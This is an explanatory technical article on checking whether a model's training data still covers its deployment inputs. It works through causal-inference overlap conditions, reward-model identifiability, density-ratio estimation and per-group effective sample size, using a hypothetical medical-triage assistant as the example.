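# Monitoring whether training data still covers deployment: density ratios, embedding coverage tests and gaps between groups

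## What overlap means, with a worked example

Coverage monitoring means checking, while a machine-learning model is in use, whether its training data contains enough examples of the inputs it now receives. A model learns its behaviour from examples, so good results on one kind of input are weak evidence about another kind that was rare in training, unless what the model learned elsewhere carries over. Coverage can also worsen after launch if a product reaches a new region, its user base gets older or younger, or people start asking the same questions in different words. Statisticians call sufficient coverage *overlap*, a term from research on cause and effect, where a fair comparison of two treatments needs patients of every kind receiving each treatment.

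### Learned policies, reward models and late labels

A *learned policy* is a rule, fitted to examples, that picks an action or an answer for each input. In a chatbot built on a language model, the input is a *prompt*, the text a user sends, and the action is the response. Nobody can write a formula for a good response, so developers often train a second model, called a *reward model*, to score responses. In the usual process, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), developers first train a language model that can follow questions, then collect human preferences and fit the reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model.

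The standard reward model has a simple form, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, write out. A person sees a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and picks one. The model gives each prompt-response pair a score r, and

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts r until the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. The reward model then scores texts that no person has rated, so coverage matters for its training data just as it does for the policy's.

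A *label* is the correct answer for an input, or a record of which response someone preferred. Labels seldom arrive with the traffic. If they did, a developer could count errors and would need little else. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and practitioner sources, 15 of which report the lack of labels as a problem. In production, labels "arrive late, never, or are removed by corrective action". Corrective action removes a label when, for example, a nurse overrules bad advice and so prevents the outcome that would have exposed it. Meanwhile the software keeps running and returns well-formed answers, which is why engineers call these failures silent.

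*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates how delayed labels affect a detector that raises an alarm when a classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, falls more than 5% below its starting level. With instant labels, the detector fired soon after the model began to degrade, but with delayed labels it could fire only after they arrived. Mental-health outcomes realistically take months to years to become known, and with delays that long the detector never fired within the simulated period.

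### Overlap, support and two kinds of shift

Overlap, or *positivity*, holds when every combination of relevant features that occurs in deployment also has a non-negligible probability in the training data. Many examples of each feature on its own are not enough, because the data may still contain few or no examples of some combinations.

A related term, *support*, means the set of inputs that a distribution can produce. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) define it precisely as the set of points for which every open region around the point, however small, has positive probability. An input is either in the support or outside it, so support doesn't capture the degrees of overlap found in practice. For example, a kind of prompt that makes up one in a million training examples is in the support, but the model may have learned nothing useful about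 it.

Taken literally, the condition can't realistically be met for text, because few prompts of any length recur word for word. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore apply it to the *causal features* of the texts, which are the properties of an input, or of an input and response together, that determine the correct output or the reward. Typical candidates are topic, type of task and factual correctness. *Latent overlap* requires only these features to overlap, so two differently worded reports of the same chest pain can count as one kind of case. However, the developer has no list of causal features. A model has to extract them from data, and it may instead pick up something that is only correlated with them, such as the length of a response.

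The usual stand-in for the unknown features is an *embedding*, the vector by which a trained network represents an input. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes it as a fixed-length list of numbers, placed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. What counts as similar depends on how developers trained the embedding model. One trained to match paraphrases may not put a question near its correct long answer. Closeness in an embedding is therefore evidence, though not proof, that two inputs share causal features.

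Deployment data can differ from training data in two ways. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and correct output stays the same. Under *conditional shift*, often called concept shift, that relation changes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) illustrates both with a model that predicts whether a person has a job. The model was trained on census data from West Virginia, and its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. Covariate shift could explain the drop if Maryland has more people of a kind that was rare in the training data or that the model always predicted poorly. The cause could also be conditional shift, if people with the same recorded characteristics have different chances of employment in the two states. Reweighting the old data or surveying the groups it missed can help with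 covariate shift. Conditional shift may require new labels for all groups, or features that the census data lacked.

Telling the two apart requires some overlap. Cai and colleagues point out that the relation between input and outcome can be compared only on inputs that are reasonably common in both training and deployment. Chen and Xia add that the training side of the comparison is undefined outside the support of the training data, so the change cannot be estimated there.

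### Three meanings of coverage

The word "coverage" has at least three technical senses in this literature, and they measure different things.

*Data coverage* describes whether the training set has enough examples near a given input or in a given *subgroup*. A subgroup is a part of the users or inputs for which someone measures performance separately. The simplest test is to count examples. In *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets* (2023), a dataset covers a subgroup if at least τ examples match it, with τ = 50 as an illustration. Subgroups can combine several attributes, and the number of combinations grows very fast as attributes are added. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) introduced a compact way to report uncovered subgroups by listing only the *maximal uncovered patterns*, which are combinations that fall below the threshold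 even though every more general version of them meets it.

The threshold is partly a matter of custom. Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Bias in Data*, cite rules of thumb of about 30 examples, or 20 to 50 for each minority subgroup, and say that the right number depends on the application. They also describe an experiment that shows why a count alone can't establish whether coverage is adequate. Classifiers had to learn which points of a picture lie inside the outline of a cat. When researchers deleted the training points from a patch around one ear, the classifiers drew the outline straight past the ear and missed 54% of the cat's points in that patch, compared with less than 5% overall. Deleting a patch far from the outline made a difference of only about 4%. Sparse data causes errors where the right answer changes within the sparse region and the model cannot infer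 the change from the surrounding data.

*Prediction-set coverage* describes the outputs of methods that return a set of candidate answers instead of one. It is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) explains that conformal prediction, the best-known family of such methods, guarantees a chosen level of coverage, say 90%, on average over the population, as long as the data are exchangeable, which roughly means that new cases come from the same source as the old. It does not guarantee 90% within each subgroup, and no method can do so in general without strong assumptions. A developer could therefore truthfully report 90% coverage for a system whose sets often miss the right answer for one kind of patient. Measuring prediction-set coverage also requires labels, whereas measuring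 data coverage does not.

The third sense belongs to the theory of language models. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask how much probability a model gives to good responses. Let π be a source of good responses and π̂ the model. Their coverage profile is the probability, over prompts x and responses y drawn from π, that

π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N.

N is the number of attempts in a scheme that samples N responses and keeps the best. A low value of the profile is good because it means that few good responses are so improbable under the model that N attempts would probably miss them. The profile concerns answers to a prompt, so a monitor of incoming prompts does not measure it. The two ideas are still related, because next-token training is unlikely to produce good coverage of a task that the training data leaves out.

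### A medical-advice assistant

A hypothetical assistant reads a patient's message and advises home care, an appointment or emergency help. Its developers trained it on 10,000 labelled prompts. The two features that matter are the problem's urgency (routine or urgent) and the patient's writing style (formal or colloquial). In deployment, two equally large groups of users, A and B, send it messages.

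| Kind of prompt | Training prompts | Share of deployment | Share within group A | Share within group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, formal | 5,400 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Routine, colloquial | 600 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Urgent, formal | 3,950 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Urgent, colloquial | 50 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

Each feature is well covered on its own, with 4,000 urgent prompts and 650 colloquial ones in the training set, far above any of the usual thresholds. But only 50 prompts, one in 200, are both urgent and colloquial. Those 50 put the combination inside the support, so it passes a yes-or-no test of support. It also passes a count threshold of 50. At a threshold of 100 it fails, and it is then a maximal uncovered pattern, because "urgent" and "colloquial" each pass alone. Neither threshold takes into account that 15% of the traffic now has this combination, but the density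 ratio does, because it divides deployment density by training density.

Urgent colloquial messages make up 2% of group A's messages and 28% of group B's. If the assistant handles them badly, group B will experience most of the errors, and a gap between the groups can open even though no rule in the system refers to group membership.

Tone belongs among the relevant features until someone has shown that the model separates it from urgency. Slang does not make a heart attack less urgent, but the assistant has to infer urgency from the words, and if it learned to do this from 3,950 formal messages, it may not recognise urgency in other language. The example also assumes that the right advice for a given prompt is the same in both groups and has not changed since training, so the shift is purely a covariate shift.

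There is some evidence of this pattern in real systems. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five language models with ten physicians on triage questions, some of them rewritten to sound more emotional or colloquial. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was about as accurate as the physicians on the original wording (91.7% against 90.5%), but its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on the emotional or colloquial versions. Some rewrites may have accidentally changed the medical content, so the team repeated the test on cases where the physicians' majority advice had stayed the same. Averaged over all types of rewriting, including changes of gender, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and the weaker Qwen2.5-32B lost 13. The physicians' accuracy hardly changed.

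Those rewrites were machine-generated, whereas *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) used real messages that mothers and caregivers had sent to a maternal-health organisation in India. Roughly four in five Hindi messages and three in four Telugu messages were romanized, meaning typed in Latin letters, as is common there. All the models tested did worse on romanized text than on native script, and the gap was still 5.4 points on average when the researchers put identical medical content into both scripts. Converting the romanized messages back into native script recovered most of the loss, which suggests that the models had the medical knowledge but failed to apply it to the unfamiliar spelling.

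Both tests used models older than the current generation, and neither showed that a shortage of training examples caused the errors. They do show that a change in wording can change triage advice even when the medical problem stays the same. *Script Gap* also shows that the wording that leads to errors can be the one most users prefer.

### What a monitor compares

A coverage monitor for the assistant would compare the training prompts with prompts from a recent period, such as the past week, once for all traffic and once for each group. The result depends on which features it compares. Urgent prompts make up 40% of both the training set and deployment, so a monitor that tracked urgency alone would report no change. One that tracked tone alone would show that colloquial messages have become far more common, but not that the training set is short of colloquial messages that are urgent. The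 group comparisons matter because the overall share of urgent colloquial prompts, 15%, matches neither group's share.

This comparison uses no labels, so the monitor can show that the assistant now works in areas where it has little training data, but not that its advice there is wrong. Naveed and colleagues make the general point that detectable drift does not necessarily mean lost performance, and in the cat experiment a gap in the data did almost no harm.

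The monitor can also miss a real problem. If new medical guidelines changed the correct advice for the same kinds of messages, the inputs would not change and the monitor would not raise an alert. In a similar case in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, statistical tests detected no shift in the three inputs that mattered most to the classifier's predictions, even as the classifier degraded. Another check, run across all 22 inputs, raised scattered alerts, but they began before any drift and were unrelated to its size.

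Some researchers try to monitor something closer to performance without waiting for labels. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a monitor that measures disagreement among plausible versions of the model and is designed to raise an alarm only when a shift makes the model worse. The monitor has statistical guarantees under certain assumptions and needs no training data once in operation, though its detection rate varied noticeably from run to run. Comparing inputs shows only whether the training data still contains the cases that users now bring, but developers can do it on the day the messages arrive.

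## Theory: what data can say about cases it does not contain

Comparing inputs can reveal that some cases are missing from the training data. Whether a developer can still learn anything about those cases is an old question in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions. Besides data, the developer needs an assumption that links the missing cases to the cases in the data, and much of the theory concerns which assumptions are sufficient.

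### Consistency, unconfoundedness and positivity

Suppose an economist wants to know how much a job-training programme raises earnings. Each person has two *potential outcomes*: their earnings with the programme and their earnings without it. The programme's effect on that person is the difference between them. Nobody observes both, so the economist has to estimate the missing one from other people's earnings, which requires three conditions.

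*Consistency* means that the earnings on record for a participant are the ones that person would have with the programme, and likewise for non-participants. It would fail if "the programme" meant different courses in different towns. *Unconfoundedness* means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, joining is unrelated to the potential outcomes. It would fail if ambitious people joined more often and the records contained nothing about ambition. *Positivity* means that people with any given set of characteristics x have some chance of joining and some chance of not joining:

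0 < P(joins | x) < 1.

The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) proves that, under these conditions, the economist can calculate the average effect from the records. For each x, the economist subtracts the mean earnings of non-participants from the mean earnings of participants, then averages the differences over the whole population. Statisticians call an effect *identifiable* if the distribution of the observable data determines it.

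Now suppose that the programme never admitted anyone over 60. There would be no earnings to average for participants over 60, and more records from the same programme would not change that. Data on younger participants would not show how training affects older people either, because it might help them more, less or not at all. Ding also mentions the philosophical difficulty that it may not be meaningful to ask what would have happened to someone under a treatment they could never have received.

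An HIV study that Ding describes is an exception. Patients qualified for antiretroviral drugs if their count of CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, was below 200 per microlitre. Every patient was therefore either certain to be treated or certain not to be, so positivity failed completely. But patients just below the threshold are almost the same as patients just above it, and comparing them gives the effect of the drugs at the threshold, provided that outcomes would otherwise change smoothly there. This assumption of smoothness replaces overlap, but it supports conclusions only a short way past the edge of the data, so the comparison cannot be used to estimate the effect for patients with a count of 600.

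Assigning the treatment at random would remove hidden causes and guarantee positivity. But *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) notes that randomised trials are often very expensive and can be unethical if the treatment might harm people.

### Preference data as an experiment on texts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply this framework to reward models. The "treatment" is the prompt x and the two responses, y and y′, that the rater sees. The outcome is the label L, which is 1 if the rater prefers y and 0 otherwise. Every possible triple has a potential outcome, L(x; y, y′), the label the rater would give if shown those texts. A developer wants to know the average potential outcome for texts that no one has rated.

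Their Proposition 1 is the counterpart of the economist's formula. Under consistency, unconfoundedness and positivity,

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′],

where E stands for an average. On the left is what people would choose if shown these texts, and on the right is what people who did see them chose. The difference between the two rewards follows from this, because the standard reward model turns a difference in scores into a probability and the developer can run that step backwards. If 70% of raters prefer y, its score is about 0.85 higher than that of y′. The scores themselves are not identifiable, since adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt would leave all the choices unchanged.

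Literal texts again can't realistically satisfy positivity, which here would have to hold for every triple of texts. Kramer, Kennedy and Opper (2026) quantify the general problem in *Causal Inference with High-Dimensional Treatments*. With n observations spread over k unordered treatments, each treatment has only about n/k observations, and without further assumptions the mean squared error cannot shrink faster than k/n. If almost every text is its own treatment, k is as large as n or larger, so collecting more texts no longer guarantees a smaller error.

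### Latent sufficiency and latent positivity

To work with causal features instead of literal texts, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make two assumptions. The first, *latent sufficiency*, is that some function g extracts features z = g(x) from the prompt, and some function h extracts features t = h(x, y) from a response in the context of its prompt, such that the reward depends on nothing else:

R(x, y) = R(z, t).

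The second, *latent positivity*, is the formal version of latent overlap:

0 < P(Z = z, T = t, T′ = t′) < 1 for all z, t and t′,

where t′ stands for the features of the second response. (For features on a continuous scale, one has to read this as a statement about density.) Proposition 2 then states that, if consistency and unconfoundedness also hold,

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | Z = z, T = t, T′ = t′].

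In other words, the average choice on texts that nobody has rated equals the average choice on rated texts with the same features.

The proof has three steps. First, sufficiency means that swapping the texts for others with the same features doesn't change the rewards, so the probability of each choice stays the same too. Second, consistency and unconfoundedness carry over from the texts to the features, because the features are functions of the texts. For example, if raters were assigned texts at random, they were also assigned features at random. Third, latent positivity ensures that the average on the right-hand side exists, because some training examples have the required features.

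The prompt's features can be ignored if the reward is a sum of one term for the prompt and one for the response, because both responses answer the same prompt and its term cancels out in the comparison. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that rewards are rarely like that. For example, a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing. The data therefore has to contain combinations of prompt features and response features, and it isn't enough for each to vary separately.

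This condition is still hard to meet. With ten yes-or-no features for the prompt and ten for each of the two responses, there are 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion. The standard reward model needs fewer because it gives each response a single score. If raters have compared A with B and B with C, adding the two score differences gives the difference between A and C, even if nobody has compared those two. But this result comes from the model's form, so if people's choices do not follow from single scores, the prediction for A and C could be wrong, and the existing comparisons might not reveal the error.

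### When users' aims shape both prompts and ratings

Preference data usually comes from people who rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves, which threatens unconfoundedness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and tend to like such answers. A reward model trained on their ratings could wrongly learn that people in general, rather than experts in particular, like jargon in answers about niche topics.

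If the developer knows each user's aim or background, C, the remedy is to estimate preferences separately for each value c. Unconfoundedness then has to hold only among users with the same c, which is easier to believe. Overlap, however, has to hold within every such group:

0 < P(Z = z, T = t, T′ = t′ | C = c) < 1 for all z, t, t′ and c.

A dataset can satisfy the earlier condition but fail this one. Suppose some raters care about helpfulness and ask for assistance with ordinary tasks, while others care about harmlessness and write prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The combined data contains both kinds of prompt but no judgements by the first group on the second group's prompts. No method can recover those judgements without further assumptions, and the reward models that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained on such data did badly on exactly those cases.

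Assigning prompts to raters at random would break the link between their aims and the prompts. Their aims would still affect their choices, though, so a model fitted to the average could serve some groups poorly. Developers seldom observe C, so they can't check the stricter condition directly.

### Why reweighting cannot fill an empty region

If features that occur in deployment have zero probability in the training data, the problem is more basic than a shortage of examples. Chen and Xia call the training relation undefined for such features because it is a conditional probability, and a training distribution determines conditional probabilities only for the inputs it can produce. Its values for other inputs can be changed without changing the training distribution. So if deployment includes inputs outside the training support, an average of the training relation over deployment inputs depends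 on values that the training distribution does not determine, and Chen and Xia call such an average arbitrary.

In the worked example, removing the 50 urgent, colloquial messages from the assistant's training set leaves 9,950 examples of three kinds. Two rules that differ only on the removed kind of message, one recommending emergency help and the other home care, fit the remaining examples equally well. Adding ten million more examples of the same three kinds would not change that.

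Reweighting doesn't help with kinds of input that are missing from the training data. It makes old data resemble deployment by weighting each training example by how common such inputs are in deployment, divided by how common they were in training. If a kind of input is missing, there are no examples to weight, and calculating the weight would require dividing by zero.

A developer can still work out limits on the overall error rate. Suppose that, in each group of users, the assistant gives wrong advice on 4% of messages of the three remaining kinds. Urgent, colloquial messages make up 15% of the traffic, and the error rate on them could be anything from 0 to 100%. The overall error rate is therefore between 3.4% and 18.4%. The range is 3.9% to 5.9% for group A, which rarely sends such messages, but 2.9% to 30.9% for group B, so the same gap in the data leaves the developer much less certain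 about group B.

Statisticians call this approach *partial identification*. *Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap* (Clivio, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one of the standard responses to missing overlap. Another is to extrapolate from regions that do overlap, which gives a single answer but requires assumptions about how outcomes or treatment probabilities behave.

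Chen and Xia offer a repair of their own, and it too relies on an assumption. They match deployment inputs with nearby training inputs, using a technique called optimal transport that makes the total distance between partners as small as possible, apart from a small adjustment that makes the matching unique. They then compare the labels of the partners. This measure of conditional shift is well defined even if the two supports have nothing in common, and it leads to a bound on the deployment error:

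deployment error ≤ training error + a × (distance between inputs) + b × (difference between partners' labels).

The constants a and b measure how abruptly the model's output and the loss can change, so the bound is informative only if neither changes too sharply. In three practical tasks, the estimated bound rose and fell with the actual error, although it was much looser for recognising objects across artistic styles. Calculating the bound also requires labels from deployment, so it can help measure how much performance has suffered only once those labels arrive. It can't supply the right answer for a kind of message that nobody has labelled.

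### Thin overlap is a problem of sample size

The original training set did have 50 urgent, colloquial messages, so the developer could have set them aside to estimate the assistant's error rate on such messages. If the true rate was 20%, the test would typically give a figure between about 9% and 31%. A larger sample from the same source would narrow that range, but no sample size would help if the source had zero probability of producing such messages.

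Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make the same distinction between near-violations of positivity, which they describe as a statistical issue, and a failure of identifiability. They also calculate how quickly the useful data runs out in a simple case. Suppose two features determine the reward, such as truthfulness and following instructions, and the differences between two responses on these features are normally distributed with correlation ρ. If one response is better on both features, raters will prefer it whatever the relative weights. Only pairs in which each response is better on one feature reveal how people trade the two off, and their share is

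1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π.

The share is 50% when ρ = 0, about 30% when ρ = 0.6 and 14% when ρ = 0.9. It reaches zero only when ρ = 1. Below that, the trade-off is identifiable, but as ρ rises the estimate depends on fewer examples, and a few odd ones can distort it.

For estimates of causal effects, the corresponding quantity is the *propensity score* e(x), the probability of treatment for a person with characteristics x. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, explain that the lowest variance a broad class of estimators can achieve contains terms of the form

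(variance of the outcome) / e(x).

A group with a 0.5% chance of treatment therefore contributes 100 times as much to that term as a group of the same size with a 50% chance. Positivity in the basic sense only rules out division by zero. To guarantee good estimates in large samples, the usual theory needs *strict overlap*, which means that for some fixed number η above zero,

η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η for practically all x.

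In a third situation, overlap looks poor but is adequate. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) describes how this can happen when analysts condition on the full text of a document because they don't know which parts matter. Irrelevant words can push the estimated propensity scores towards 0 or 1, even though the features that influence both treatment and outcome overlap well. The paper distinguishes this "observational-level" violation from a real one, because only the real one makes the effect non-identifiable. A coverage monitor can raise the same kind of false alarm if it compares texts on details that don't affect the right answer, and embeddings can introduce such errors themselves.

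### More features, less overlap

Recording more features, such as tone, dialect, age and medical history, leaves fewer hidden causes. D'Amour and colleagues showed that it also has a drawback.

The study concerns treated and untreated people, but the mathematics applies to any two distributions, so the two groups can instead be training inputs and deployment inputs. If we pool equal numbers of both, e(x) is the probability that an input with features x came from deployment. Strict overlap with η = 0.1 then means that no kind of input is more than nine times as common in one group as in the other.

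Let p be the number of features, and let μₖ and νₖ be the averages of feature k in the two groups. For groups of equal size, strict overlap implies

(1/p) Σₖ |μₖ − νₖ| ≤ √(λB / p), where B = 1/(η(1 − η)) − 4.

The left side is the average gap between the two groups' means. On the right, λ is the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, which is their greatest variance along any single direction. The bound holds with either group's λ, so one can use the smaller. B does not depend on p. If the features are independent and each has a variance of 1, then λ = 1, and for η = 0.1 the right side is about 2.67/√p. The average gap can then be at most 0.27 standard deviations with 100 features, and at most 0.027 with 10,000. With many such features, strict overlap therefore forces the two groups' means to be nearly identical on average.

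The reason is that small differences add up. Suppose there are 400 independent, normally distributed features, and the mean of each differs by a fifth of a standard deviation between training and deployment. The two groups would look much the same on any one feature, but the best possible classifier, using all 400, could tell which group an input came from with about 98% accuracy. Strict overlap rules this out, because it limits every classifier's accuracy to at most 1 − η, which is 90% in this example. Collecting more examples would not help, because the result is about the underlying populations and does not depend on sample size.

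If the features are strongly correlated, so that most of their variance lies along a few directions, λ can grow in proportion to p, and the right side of the bound then no longer shrinks. A thousand features that mostly repeat the same few facts behave like a few features. Some embeddings could therefore avoid the worst of the problem, but each one has to be checked.

If the developer tracks only a few features, a hidden cause may be at work and the apparent overlap may be misleading. Tracking many features makes hidden causes less likely but makes overlap implausible. In the worked example, tracking urgency alone hid the gap, but if the monitor also tracked tone, spelling, message length and time of day, almost every new message might look unlike anything in the training set.

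When overlap is poor, a common response is *trimming*, or dropping the cases for which e(x) is too close to 0 or 1. D'Amour and colleagues show that this can remove most of the data when there are many features. If the best classifier separates the groups with 98% accuracy, at most 20% of cases can have an e(x) between 0.1 and 0.9. The result also applies only to the cases that remain. For a deployed assistant, the evidence in this example would cover at most a fifth of the traffic.

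### Structure can replace overlap

Another response is to compress the features. Clivio and colleagues measure poor overlap by the average squared density ratio over the control group, which corresponds to the training data here. The measure equals 1 if the two distributions are identical and rises as they separate. They prove that replacing the features with any function of them never increases the measure. For the medical-advice assistant, the measure is 5.6 with both urgency and tone, 2.3 with tone alone and exactly 1 with urgency alone.

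A representation can improve overlap by discarding information that matters. One that mapped every message to the same vector would have perfect overlap and be useless. Clivio and colleagues give a formula for the bias that a representation adds by discarding information. The bias is zero if the representation keeps everything in the features that predicts the average outcome without treatment. Statisticians call such a summary a *prognostic score*, and latent sufficiency is a similar condition on the causal features. In their simulations, correctly specified prognostic scores did better than the raw features and most alternatives. A developer who sees good overlap in an embedding therefore still has to check whether the embedding dropped information that predicts the outcome.

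The conditions in Propositions 1 and 2 are also sufficient but not necessary, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress. They note that weaker conditions may be enough if the data comes from several environments, such as different hospitals or groups of users. Suppose accurate replies are nearly always long in one hospital's data but often short in another's. Even if neither dataset contains every combination, a relation between accuracy and preference that holds in both is more likely to be causal than one that appears in only one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar leave a full treatment of this case to future work.

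Other assumptions can also support conclusions about cases the data does not cover. D'Amour and colleagues note that if a treatment has the same effect on everyone, overlap in just part of the population is enough, because the effect estimated there applies to the rest. And if most of the k treatments have nearly the same average outcome, the error of the methods of Kramer and colleagues can depend on k only logarithmically. Such assumptions can be reasonable in some applications, and they explain how models can do well on inputs unlike any they were trained on. But data from the covered region cannot confirm that the assumptions also hold in the uncovered one.

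### Which features are causal

Proposition 2 takes the functions g and h as given, but in practice a model has to learn them. If the model leaves out a causal feature, its predicted rewards are biased and a monitor can miss a gap in coverage. The monitor can also report gaps that don't matter if the model includes a feature that is merely correlated.

No general procedure gets this right from observation alone. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) explains that hidden variables generally cannot be identified from texts or images without further assumptions, even if they are independent of each other. Many different sets of hidden features could have produced the same data. Similarly, Ding calls unconfoundedness "fundamentally untestable", so an analyst has to defend it with knowledge of the subject.

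Stronger assumptions make some positive results possible. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) assumes that a text's representation is a reversible mixture of factors that affect the reward and factors that don't. Under additional conditions, the method can recover the relevant factors up to an invertible transformation, which keeps all their information but may stretch, bend or mix them together. The recovered factors would be good enough for estimating density ratios, which such a transformation leaves unchanged, but not for a monitor that relies on distances, because two inputs that were close together could end up far apart.

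Poor overlap makes the causal features harder to find. If every urgent message in the training data were formal and every routine one colloquial, a developer could not tell from the data whether the correct advice depends on urgency or on tone. A model that had learned to react to tone would pass every test on data from the same source. The developer would need messages that break this pattern, such as colloquial descriptions of an emergency, which the training set lacks.

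## Estimating density ratios and setting alarms on them

A developer who suspects that the training data has too few of some kinds of messages needs to find out which kinds, and how large the shortage is for each group of users. The ratio between the training density and the deployment density measures this shortage. Most methods estimate the ratio directly, because estimating the two densities separately and dividing is inefficient or unstable when they are intractable or very different, according to *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025).

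### From a classifier to a density ratio

A common method is to train a classifier to tell deployment inputs from training inputs. The developer pools n₁ deployment inputs, marked W = 1, with n₀ training inputs, marked W = 0. If p₁ and p₀ are the two densities, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an input with features x came from deployment:

P(W = 1 | x) = n₁p₁(x) / (n₁p₁(x) + n₀p₀(x)).

The probability that it came from training has the same denominator, with n₀p₀(x) on top. Dividing the two gives the odds,

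P(W = 1 | x) / P(W = 0 | x) = (n₁/n₀) × p₁(x)/p₀(x),

and the last fraction is the density ratio. Solving for it gives

density ratio = (n₀/n₁) × odds.

Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021) derive the formula in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* for samples of equal size, where the odds equal the density ratio, and mention that other cases need a scaling factor. This factor is easy to forget. In the medical-advice assistant example, with 10,000 training prompts and 2,000 deployment prompts (1,000 from each group), leaving it out would make every ratio five times too small.

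| Kind of prompt | Training prompts | Deployment prompts | Odds | Ratio, all traffic | Ratio, group A | Ratio, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, formal | 5,400 | 800 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 1.11 | 0.37 |
| Routine, colloquial | 600 | 400 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 5.00 |
| Urgent, formal | 3,950 | 500 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Urgent, colloquial | 50 | 300 | 6.00 | 30 | 4 | 56 |

The pool holds 300 urgent, colloquial prompts from deployment and 50 from training. An ideal classifier would give such a prompt an 86% probability (300/350) of coming from deployment. The odds are then 6, and the density ratio is 6 times the scaling factor of 5, or 30. Each group's column comes from the same calculation with only that group's 1,000 messages, so the scaling factor is 10.

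Real prompts are not already sorted into categories, so *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) turns each prompt into an embedding and trains the classifier on the embeddings. In preference data, each case consists of a prompt and two responses. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) encodes the three texts separately and estimates the ratio only from features that stay the same when the responses are swapped. It also scores each example with a classifier that did not train on that example, because a flexible classifier could otherwise memorise which sample each text came from.

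The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate, not just correctly ranked. If it put urgent, colloquial prompts at 95% instead of 86%, the odds would be 19 and the estimated ratio would be 95 instead of about 30. The AUC, the usual summary of a classifier's performance, can also mislead. It is the chance that a random deployment input scores higher than a random training input, so it is 0.5 if the classifier cannot tell the samples apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly. In the example, the best possible AUC is 0.66, which looks like a mild shift even though one kind of message is 30 times as common as in training.

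Other estimators do without the classifier. KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, writes the ratio as a weighted sum of simple non-negative functions. It picks the weights so that the training density, multiplied by the estimated ratio, comes as close as possible to the deployment density, while the ratio averages 1 over the training data. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) also describes a variant that models the logarithm of the ratio and needs no such constraints. Another method, uLSIF (unconstrained least-squares importance fitting), minimises the average squared error of the estimated ratio r̂ over the training data. This amounts to minimising

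½ × (training average of r̂²) − (deployment average of r̂).

The unknown true ratio has dropped out, so the developer can calculate the expression from the two samples.

*Fisher Random Walk* (2025) used a method related to uLSIF to evaluate language models. It compressed each question's embedding to six numbers, then reweighted exam questions on clinical knowledge to resemble questions on college medicine. The reweighted results closely matched those on the actual college-medicine questions and differed noticeably from the unweighted results. The two topics are closely related, so the test involved only a moderate shift.

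### Effective sample size for each group

The *effective sample size* (ESS) condenses the ratios into one number, the number of equally weighted examples that carry as much information as the reweighted training set. If wᵢ is the ratio of training example i, then

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size (ESS) equals the number of examples when all weights are equal and is close to 1 when one example has nearly all the weight. *Ratio-of-mediator-probability weighting for causal mediation analysis* (2026) traces the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish and reports the ESS together with the largest share of the total weight held by any one example.

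For all traffic in the example, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 56,212. The ESS is therefore 10,000² / 56,212, or about 1,779. The 50 urgent, colloquial prompts account for 80% of the sum of squares, because each has a weight of 30.

The same calculation with each group's own ratios gives an ESS of about 8,994 for group A and 575 for group B. A developer could therefore estimate the assistant's error rate for group B from the 10,000 training prompts only about as precisely as from 575 labelled messages from group B. A team that checked only the overall ESS of 1,779 might conclude that coverage was adequate. Clinical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a study over time, and *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (2026) warns that an acceptable overall ESS can conceal nearly empty groups late in the follow-up.

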